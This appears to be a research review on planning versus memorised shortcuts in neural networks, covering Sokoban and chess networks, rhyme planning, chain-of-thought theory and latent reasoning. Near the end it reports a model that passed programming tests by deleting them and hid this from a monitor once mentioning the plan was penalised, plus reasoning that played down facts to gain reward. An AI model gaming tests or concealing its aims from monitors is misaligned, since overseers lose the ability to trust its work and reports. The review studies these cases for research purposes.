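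Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it. They collected the activations entering each set of weights and the gradients at its output, using about 20 million tokens of text. They used these to split the weights into components and rank the components by average curvature. They then removed the flattest components from parts of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, keeping enough components to preserve 60% of the total curvature.

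Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards 3.4%. Other abilities declined by very different amounts:

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
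| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one arithmetic problem, the edit damaged the model's calculation but not its plan for solving it. The problem involved three towns, one with 20 sheep, a second with four times as many, and a third with twice as many as the second. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

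Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few percentage points at most, but accuracy on who heads a company, among the rarest kinds in the test, fell by 78% of its original level.

An experiment with image classifiers gives clearer evidence about memorising, because the researchers knew what the network had to memorise. They gave 10% of the training images random labels. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. The network could already recognise most of the images by a general method, but the memorised labels overrode it.

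The losses in arithmetic are harder to interpret. They fit Nikankin and colleagues' account that the model uses many narrow rules, but Merullo and colleagues caution that the flat directions could also contain precise, sophisticated structure, such as the helix method. Curvature averaged over ordinary text mainly reflects how widely the model uses a direction, so a correct algorithm that few passages require could look as flat as a stored quotation. A search for planning circuits would face the same difficulty, since such a circuit might be able to solve a wide range of problems but rarely be active.

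### What the methods leave open

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in the successful cases, they can explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model leaves some activity unexplained and takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attends to one word and not another. They found signs of planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined, but couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rest or their method had missed the planning.

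Other methods can find only what the researchers know to look for. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rules from patterns that people can recognise, and Sasaki and colleagues compared a fixed set of explanations. Knocking out a component can also understate its importance if another component does the same job. This difficulty is common, since almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied activated several paths in parallel.

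Most of these experiments also examine a single forward pass on a short prompt, so they leave out written reasoning. The models are mostly small or old, and even the 2026 studies use open models of at most about 70 billion parameters. Anthropic has released its tracing tools for open models, but the demonstrations of multi-step reasoning use some of the smallest open models. The balance between memorised shortcuts and general-purpose reasoning may change as models get larger. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its internal concepts between languages than a smaller, less capable model did.

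Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a cruder measurement on a wider range of model sizes. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, they found that harder inputs concentrate a model's final activations in fewer dimensions. When they trained a small transformer on invented facts, its activations spread across more dimensions for material it had mastered. Models may therefore process familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently, but the trend is noisy for individual prompts, and the measurement doesn't show which circuits are involved.

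It can also be unclear how to classify a circuit once it has been found. The feature for 6 and 9 uses a stored answer instead of calculating, which makes it a shortcut. Together with the path for rough size, it forms a procedure that can add pairs of numbers the model has never seen together. It is consistent to call the feature a shortcut and the whole procedure general, but then counting stored answers would reveal little about how well the model handles new problems. The count would also reveal little about planning, because a route planner can look up the distance between two junctions and still search for the best way across town.

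## Whether training produces internal planning

Planning is easiest to recognise inside a network when the task needs long plans but has simple rules. Researchers have therefore often used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Guez and colleagues designed the network that most of this research examines. It is recurrent, running its three layers three times before every move with the same weights each time, and keeping its internal state from one move to the next. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a version with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 four-box levels. The network lost 0.1 points of reward for every move and gained 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for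 solving the level.

The researchers trained the network with model-free reinforcement learning, giving it no search program and no model of the game. Psychologists use "model-free" to describe habit, but here the term describes only the training, so the network could still learn to plan.

### How the network builds and drops a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of what this network does. The network's internal state consists of 96 grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. Many channels stand for a direction, so a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Together, these channels hold a route across the board, such as two squares down and then two to the right. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the network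 can plan to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across the same square.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets produce high activations next to them.
2. Other weights extend these activations one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
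3. Walls produce negative activations. The extension weights pass these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Working from both ends saves time. If a box is ten squares from its target and each end advances one square per round, the two paths meet after five rounds instead of ten. The extension weights are a partial model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after each push.

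Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's activations. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the path channels made the network switch to the intended move in 88.1% of cases. In one level, they turned the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network kept a plan that ran through the wall.

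Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed whole plans in a similar network. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They then altered its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long route. Making these changes in the last layer led the player to take the long route in 98.8% of attempts. In levels where the aim was to send a box the long way round, the changes worked in 80.6% of attempts. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

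Bush and colleagues marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. This is strong evidence that it was planning, because a stored list of moves for the short route would not include the moves for the long one.

### What extra time adds

The network also solves more levels if it can run longer before it moves. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) showed it the starting position for six extra steps without letting it act, which raised its success rate by 4.7%. During those steps, the plan they could read from its activations became longer and more accurate. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

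Training also produced a way to gain time for planning. At the start of a level, the network often walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Giving it six extra steps of computation before the first move removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced much of the walking.

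A stored answer would be available immediately, so extra time shouldn't improve it. Bush and colleagues found that the network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when its plans became readable.

The planning circuits persisted through longer training. The mechanism by which directions suppress one another appeared within 19 million training steps and was still present after two billion. As training continued, the benefit of extra computation time slowly declined on medium-difficulty levels but held steady on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network had become better at pausing at the right times. It may also have started to handle some of the easier work with quick responses.

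The network was probably too small to memorise the solutions. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in transformers, it could store about 4.6 million bits, or about five bits per training level. A typical solution has 30 moves, each in one of four directions, and takes up to 60 bits to store. The estimate is rough because the network isn't a transformer, but the gap is large.

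### Whether it is a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides about the work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but say it has only "sort of a value function".

A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a position or an action. In this network, the strength of a path's activations plays a similar role. Targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the stronger of two competing paths. But each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a true estimate of reward would be lower for longer paths, and the activations do not reflect length in this way.

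To show this, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares to complete on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. The network seems to favour whichever route connects to the target first. In ordinary play, that is usually the shortest, so the network can usually pick the shortest route without representing route lengths.

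In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. They found no representation of each plan's value, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with how many positions A\* would explore. The later work resolves much of this doubt because it found competing paths and the mechanism that chooses between them. Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition now depends on whether this competition counts as scoring the paths against an objective.

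The Sokoban network fits the definition of goal-directed computation more easily, because it represents boxes reaching targets, predicts where pushes lead and acts on the result. It can plan for targets in new places, but the weights that respond to target squares fix the kind of outcome it plans for, so it is much less flexible than the retargetable planner Wentworth describes. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route.

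### Strong chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the chess program Stockfish 16's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to make this estimate, and it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The transformers, which have no recurrent loop within a forward pass, were given only the position and the move.

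To play a game, a simple program runs the transformer once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Any look-ahead beyond that has to happen inside the network. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. The researchers also compared it with other programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero:

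| Player | Search program used during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Memorising positions can't explain the transformer's results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. It had learned something that generalises to new positions, but it performed much worse than the program it imitated.

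The transformer also sometimes failed to finish a winning game. In the training data, every forced checkmate had the same 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the transformer could switch from one winning line to another without completing either.

### Why imitating a search can produce either result

Suppose *V*(*s*) is the chance that the player about to move will win from position *s*. If we ignore draws, perfect play gives

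*V*(*s*) = max over moves *a* of [1 − *V*(*s*ₐ)]

where *s*ₐ is the position after move *a*, with the opponent to play. A search program applies this rule repeatedly, then estimates the value of the positions where it stops.

A network trained on the program's evaluations can learn to compute *V*(*s*) directly from features such as material and king safety. It can also learn to do a partial search, estimating the values of a few later positions in its middle layers and combining them. The loss doesn't show which method the network has learned.

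Such a network cannot search every possible continuation. With about 30 legal moves in each chess position, there are about 27,000 ways to play the next three moves. But learned judgement could narrow these to a few promising lines, and even a short look-ahead would improve predictions in positions where a good move looks bad at first. A sacrifice, for example, can look like a mistake unless one considers the move that follows the capture.

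Ruoss and colleagues' tests of depth are consistent with some internal look-ahead. They varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, those with eight solved 79.5%, and those with 16 solved 81.3%. Networks with 32 layers did no better. But extra layers can also help a network recognise more complicated patterns, so the improvement could come from either search or a better direct mapping.

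### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's move-choosing network without its search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. It has separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could check whether it stored information about future moves in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

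"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its activations at h4 should affect that choice.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, replacing the network's activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. When they patched the destination of the player's second move, the odds of the correct first move fell, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%. They also identified an attention head that often carries information from the second move's destination back to the first move's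 destination. A simple classifier predicted the second move's destination from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from those of an untrained network.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play, at least on puzzles the researchers chose because they were hard to solve without looking ahead. It doesn't show that the network compares different lines.

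Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disrupting the network's processing of a later move in one line often made it more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it compares the two. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh move from the current position, counting both players' moves, though the traces of the most distant moves were weak.

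Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Some attention heads mattered mainly in positions that led to checkmate, and others mainly in positions that didn't. But the most important head seemed to respond to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred in the next three moves or two moves later. That would make it a reusable part of a look-ahead procedure, even if its range is narrow.

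Look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move each layer of the same network would have chosen. They found 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests still detected look-ahead on these puzzles, but the last layers shifted towards safer moves and away from sacrifices.

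When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the network's emphasis on avoiding threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 more but made it fail 129 it had solved before, so the caution is sometimes useful. The training objective doesn't explain the network's failures, because when the researchers ran the search that provides Leela's training targets, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its attempts to the right move.

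In these puzzles, the network computes the right answer, but a general tendency to play safe moves outweighs it. This is a real case of the conflict between a planned detour and a stored route over a closed bridge. A test that looked only at the chosen moves would not detect the look-ahead.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

This kind of research is harder with language models. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso gave the difficulty of identifying a language model's goals as one reason for choosing Sokoban. Rhyming poetry is a useful exception, because the last word of a line must meet a condition known before the line begins.

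When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to the summary in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), these features both controlled the rhyming word and helped to produce a context that suited it.

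Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added features for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though this didn't rhyme. The model had therefore represented an outcome in advance and chosen words that led to it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had predicted how the line would turn out with each candidate word.

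Training a model to predict one token at a time can still encourage it to prepare a rhyme in advance. Later positions can use the activations at the line break, so an error in predicting the rhyming word produces a gradient that reaches back to those activations. Guessing which rhyming word the poet intended also helps the model predict the words leading up to it.

Such planning tends to increase with scale, but not in every model family. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. In Gemma 3 models, the classifiers did better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, and this advantage grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. These results show that the activations contain information about the rhyme, but not that the model uses it.

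*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing activations at the line break could steer Gemma 2 9B towards a particular family of rhymes, but the same method failed on Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the line break in the middle of a couplet, where a rhyme was due, but not at the break after the couplet, where no rhyme was needed. The corresponding feature in Llama did not respond to the line break in this way. The two models are almost the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference.

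*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that larger Qwen 3 models planned more successfully in other tests but did little planning when completing couplets. The larger models still rhymed more than half the time. A model can rhyme without planning if it writes most of the line and then chooses a rhyming word that fits, so good rhymes alone are not evidence of planning.

### Gradient descent inside a prompt

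Some researchers have used "mesa-optimisation" to mean gradient descent that a transformer carries out during a forward pass, which is quite different from planning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that a transformer can learn from the examples in its prompt this way, adjusting temporary quantities in its activations rather than its weights.

The linear regression task shows how this could work. Call the example inputs *x*ᵢ, their outputs *y*ᵢ and the new input *x*. Suppose the model starts with a temporary rule *w* = 0 and measures the error on the examples as

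*L*(*w*) = ½ Σ (*w* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent gives *w* = η Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where η is the step size. The prediction is then

*w* · *x* = η Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*)

A simplified attention layer can calculate this sum directly. It multiplies each example's output by how well that example's input matches the new one, then adds up the results. Suppose the hidden rule is to double the input, the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the step size η is 0.2. For a new input of 3, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3), or 6. A single step gives the exact answer here only because the step size suits the examples.

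*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to models that predict the next item in a sequence, and proposes that they build a temporary model of each sequence as they read it. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that the trained transformer performs one step of gradient descent when the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not perform ordinary gradient descent on this problem. The hypothesis is right in some simplified cases, but these results don't establish it for language models trained on ordinary text.

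Taufeeque and colleagues object that in-context regression is not agentic behaviour, even if it is optimisation. The calculation's only objective is to fit the examples in the prompt. The calculation doesn't represent a state of the world to bring about, or predict what different actions would do. One gradient step also doesn't compare candidate answers, so as with Gauss-Jordan elimination, whether it counts as "search" depends on what the word means. In-context gradient descent would be a general learning procedure, but a network could have it without being able to plan.

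### Conditions that favoured planning

The Sokoban network, the clearest case of planning, combined recurrence, varied levels and a reward for long-range success. Recurrence lets the network store one copy of the rule for extending a path and apply it repeatedly, which avoids the duplication that makes search inefficient in an ordinary transformer. There were too many levels for the network to memorise, but they all followed the same rules, as the diversity argument requires. The reward made planning worthwhile because one wrong push could lose the network the 10 points for solving the level.

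Recurrence helps with planning but isn't essential. Leela's network looks a few moves ahead without it, and Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without a recurrent loop. Leela was trained on the results of an earlier program's searches, which contained information about the distant consequences of moves. Those results allowed its look-ahead to develop, so Leela is weaker evidence that training on ordinary text would produce planning.

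The Sokoban network's architecture probably helped too. The network applies the same weights to every square, and a push has the same effect everywhere on the board, so a rule learned in one place works everywhere else. Language has no such grid. Because the Sokoban network had all these advantages at once, the experiments can't show how much each contributed or which of them a language model could do without.

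## How written reasoning changes the choice

The argument that limited computation pushes models towards shortcuts depends on a model having only one forward pass to reach its answer. A model that writes out a chain of thought has many passes. If asked for directions to a hospital, it can write down the first junction, use that to work out the next, and continue until the route is complete.

### How written steps add depth

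Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe the process with a function *f*, which stands for one forward pass. It takes the text so far, *x*, and returns one more token. Repeating it gives

*f*⁰(*x*) = *x*  and  *f*ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = *f*ᵏ(*x*) · *f*(*f*ᵏ(*x*))

where the dot means adding the new token to the end of the text. Each token can depend on everything the model computed to produce the one before. By the hundredth token, a model with 50 layers can have used up to 5,000 layers in sequence.

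A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to fit a calculation such as parity into a single pass. It writes the running answer after each bit, so the next pass needs only that answer and the next bit. The four-entry rule for combining two bits is then enough for a string of any length, and the model doesn't need a table of counts.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps, compared with the length of the input, *n*:

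| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that yield to a fixed number of parallel rounds |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to *n* | Any task for a machine with a limited number of states |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

For example, a transformer that writes a number of reasoning steps proportional to *n*² can decide whether any route leads from one junction to another in a town full of one-way streets, however large the town.

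The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a simple computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each written token records one action, so the text serves as the computer's memory. To read the current symbol, the transformer adds up the past moves to work out the computer's position, finds the last time the computer was there, and looks up what it wrote.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing transformers with logic circuits. Both results rely on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has ruled out that circuits of fixed depth can solve everything in the last row of the table.

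The theorems also concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) summarises evidence that written reasoning gets much worse when a problem needs more steps than the training examples did, even in 2025 reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Some of this decline comes from small errors, which add up over a long chain unless the model checks its work.

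### The reverse of amortisation

Some researchers describe written reasoning as "un-amortisation", because the model pays for the calculation again with each question instead of once during training.

The steps are also easier to learn than a direct mapping from question to answer. Someone who saw only every tenth move of many chess games would struggle to work out the rules, even though each move is simple. Similarly, a model that answers directly has to learn where every possible sequence of steps leads, while a model that writes out each step needs to learn only what one step does.

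Writing out its reasoning also lets a model reuse the same circuit each time it repeats a step, whereas an ordinary transformer needs duplicate circuits to repeat a step within one pass. A general procedure therefore takes up much less of the network when the model can write.

Each pass is still amortised in Millidge's sense, since it maps the text so far directly to the next token. A model could also have memorised the order of the steps, like a student who has learned a template for one kind of exam question. Written reasoning makes a general procedure easier to carry out, but a model can still fill its chain of thought with memorised responses.

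### What reward on checkable answers strengthens

Developers now train language models extensively by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the results. One common method weights the update for each attempt by that attempt's reward minus the average reward for the problem.

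Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Training makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, including tokens that didn't help, and every token in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. DAPO, one of the training methods used in *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), leaves out problems where the attempts all fail or all succeed.

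Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore only start from successes that the model already produces now and then. Whether it can go on to build new procedures is disputed. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, it solves the problem with probability

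1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. This suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more likely, and had narrowed the range of approaches the models tried.

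Researchers at Nvidia got a different result the same year when they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. The earlier finding may also overstate what the original models could do, because wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer.

The two results are easier to reconcile if a solution consists of many steps. Suppose a problem needs ten steps in a row, and the original model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem about 60% of the time. The model can now finish problems it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step. Training on those successes can teach it to attempt still longer problems.

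### Compiling written steps into the weights

If training tends to replace repeated calculation with shortcuts, a model should be able to learn to reach answers without writing out its steps. Two experiments in 2024 tested this directly.

Deng, Choi and Shieber first trained models to write out every step, then removed the steps a few at a time, training further after each removal, until only the answer remained. With this method, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. Training on only questions and answers failed on numbers longer than four digits.

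There are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the model can't have memorised the products. It learned a procedure that fits into a limited number of layers, which is possible for multiplication because a network can compute many of the partial products and sums in parallel. The model also runs another forward pass for each digit of the answer, which has up to 18 digits, so it could spread the calculation over several passes.

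The method worked less well on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematical word problems, than on multiplication. With it, Mistral 7B answered 51% of the problems correctly without written steps, compared with 38% after ordinary training on answers alone and 68% when it wrote out its working. Unlike multiplication, which always follows the same steps, word problems each need different ones. Training could also fail if the written steps were removed too quickly.

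Yu and colleagues at Meta tried a simpler method. They had a model answer questions slowly, kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, and trained the model to give those answers immediately. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, Llama 2 scored 30% when it answered immediately and 44.5% with a slow method that first rephrased the question. After training, it scored 98% when answering immediately. It outperformed its own slow answers because the researchers had filtered out the inconsistent ones. But the same approach failed for chain of thought on GSM8K, where the trained model did no better than one that had always answered immediately.

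These results suggest that a model can compile a calculation if the calculation is short or its steps are always the same. They give much less reason to think it can do this for varied problems, where a general procedure is most useful.

Later work has often replaced the written steps with internal ones instead of eliminating them. Pan and colleagues describe models that do extra computation with internal "thought tokens" or repeated updates, and that often learn to use it by imitating written reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) presents one such model, which passes internal states from one part of the input to the next. On word problems like those Deng and colleagues used, it was about 8% more accurate than their method and ran 2.66 times as fast as written reasoning. On questions that combine two facts, it did about as well as written reasoning. Such a model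 still works through the steps in order without writing them as text, so it hasn't compressed the calculation into a shortcut.

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, tested whether the beginning of a chain of thought predicts its end. In a small study of two Llama models, Anderson trained a separate network to predict a model's final internal state from its state at the start of its reasoning. On new legal classification problems, a decoder recovered the right answer from the predicted state 63.6% of the time, about ten percentage points better than simpler methods. However, the decoder was itself trained, and the wording of a case may often be enough to guess the right legal category, so the result is only weak evidence that the intermediate reasoning steps were unnecessary.

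### What models can do without writing

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has measured how well models answer questions when they must answer immediately. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), he wrote questions that chain together unrelated facts. In one, the model must name the state flower of the nth US state to join the union, where n is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. It has to get from Pushkin to 37, then to Nebraska, then to goldenrod.

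| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt chose facts that would rarely appear together, so remembered pairings are an unlikely explanation. All the models scored at or near chance with four facts. The Gemini figures are less certain because nobody outside Google can fully switch off that model's reasoning, and some reasoning could have gone undetected.

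The two newer models did better when the prompt ended with irrelevant text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Such filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three facts from 18% to 34%. It probably helps by giving the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. Unlike written reasoning, it does not lengthen the chain of computation, because the text is fixed in advance and so no result from the top layer returns to the bottom as a new token.

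Another test suggests that depth is not the only limit. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 combined two or three facts without error, and combined four correctly more than 75% of the time. The model therefore has enough layers for at least four lookups in a row. Its difficulty with remembered facts may come from the layers in which it stores them, as when a model identifies a state too late to look up its capital.

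In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. One was to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (the answer is 105). The model solved 45% of the problems when it had to answer immediately, 51% when it also had filler tokens or repeats of the problem, and 90.6% when it could reason in writing first. With repeats, it solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school student three or four minutes.

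Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. On the same problems, without filler or repeats, Claude 3 Haiku solved 9.7%, GPT-4.1 20% and Claude Opus 4 37%. In a follow-up, Greenblatt estimated that the length of problem the best models can solve this way had doubled about every nine months. The growth is uneven, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5 at chaining facts. GPT-6 Astra's large lead on long chains of small calculations shows that progress continued in 2026, although some of that lead came from statistical tricks.

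Smaller models still do much worse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether transformers could give a person's birth year when they had to find it through a second person. All of them answered one-step questions almost perfectly. On two-step questions, most scored close to chance, and only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over the others.

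Facts learned late in training are also harder to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A fully general circuit for chaining facts should have worked in both cases. The results fit better with a circuit that works only when the facts are stored in suitable layers.

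### Why training drops some steps and keeps others

Reinforcement learning can push models away from written reasoning even when the reasoning helps. Sanyal and colleagues trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters under two sets of rules. The strict rules rewarded only responses with reasoning followed by an answer, while the flexible rules also accepted an answer alone. Under the flexible rules, every model stopped writing out its reasoning.

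Dropping the reasoning usually made the models less accurate. In 21 of 24 comparisons across mathematics, programming and logic, the strict rules gave the better result. On GSM8K, the largest model scored 94.6% under the strict rules and 86.4% under the flexible ones. The models dropped the reasoning even when the longer format earned up to four times as much reward.

In a further experiment, Sanyal and colleagues rewarded three formats, each adding to the requirements of the one before. The models learned the simplest first. As with ordinary gradient descent, training seems to strengthen whatever brings an immediate gain, and it can then stop there. However, these models were fairly small, and other training runs have had the opposite result. DeepSeek-R1, trained without a length penalty, learned to write very long chains of thought.

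A length penalty makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each token of reasoning costs *λ*. Writing out the steps is worthwhile when

*p*(with steps) − *p*(without) > *λ* × number of tokens

If 1,000 tokens of reasoning raise accuracy from 45% to 90%, they are worth writing as long as the per-token penalty *λ* is below 0.00045. If the model can answer a familiar question with 99% accuracy without reasoning, they are worth writing only if *λ* is below 0.00001. A moderate penalty therefore removes the reasoning from familiar questions and leaves it on hard ones. Millidge predicted this division, with the general procedure in the text and the stored responses in the weights.

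Without a penalty, a model may keep writing steps it no longer needs. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares these steps to vestigial organs and attributes them to reward reinforcing everything in a successful attempt. In the main example, a model earned reward for approving or rejecting loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. It wrote out its reasoning each time and followed the rule in 99.5% of cases.

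Andy Arditi then forced the trained model to answer without any reasoning. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. The model therefore made much of the decision without the written steps. But the steps may have helped, since the share of mistakes rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7% without them. Arditi attributes the extra mistakes to the unfamiliar format, which may be right, since the model had not been trained to answer this way.

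The same explanation accounts for misleading reasoning. When the rule was to approve applicants with a negative net income, a model that mentioned income tended to reject them, which was sensible but lost the reward. Training therefore favoured attempts that ignored income or played it down, even as the model learned the rule. In an OpenAI experiment that the post also discusses, a model had learned to pass programming tests by deleting them. After a monitor began to penalise any mention of this plan, the model wrote long, apparently sincere attempts to solve the problem but still deleted the tests.

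Written reasoning can also prevent a shortcut from forming. If the last line of the working already contains the answer, the final step only has to copy it, so there is almost no gradient to build a circuit that reaches the answer directly. In the loan task, the rule was simple enough to apply in one forward pass and was often missing from the written reasoning, so training had to strengthen a direct route. A long proof has no such route because it is too complex for one forward pass.

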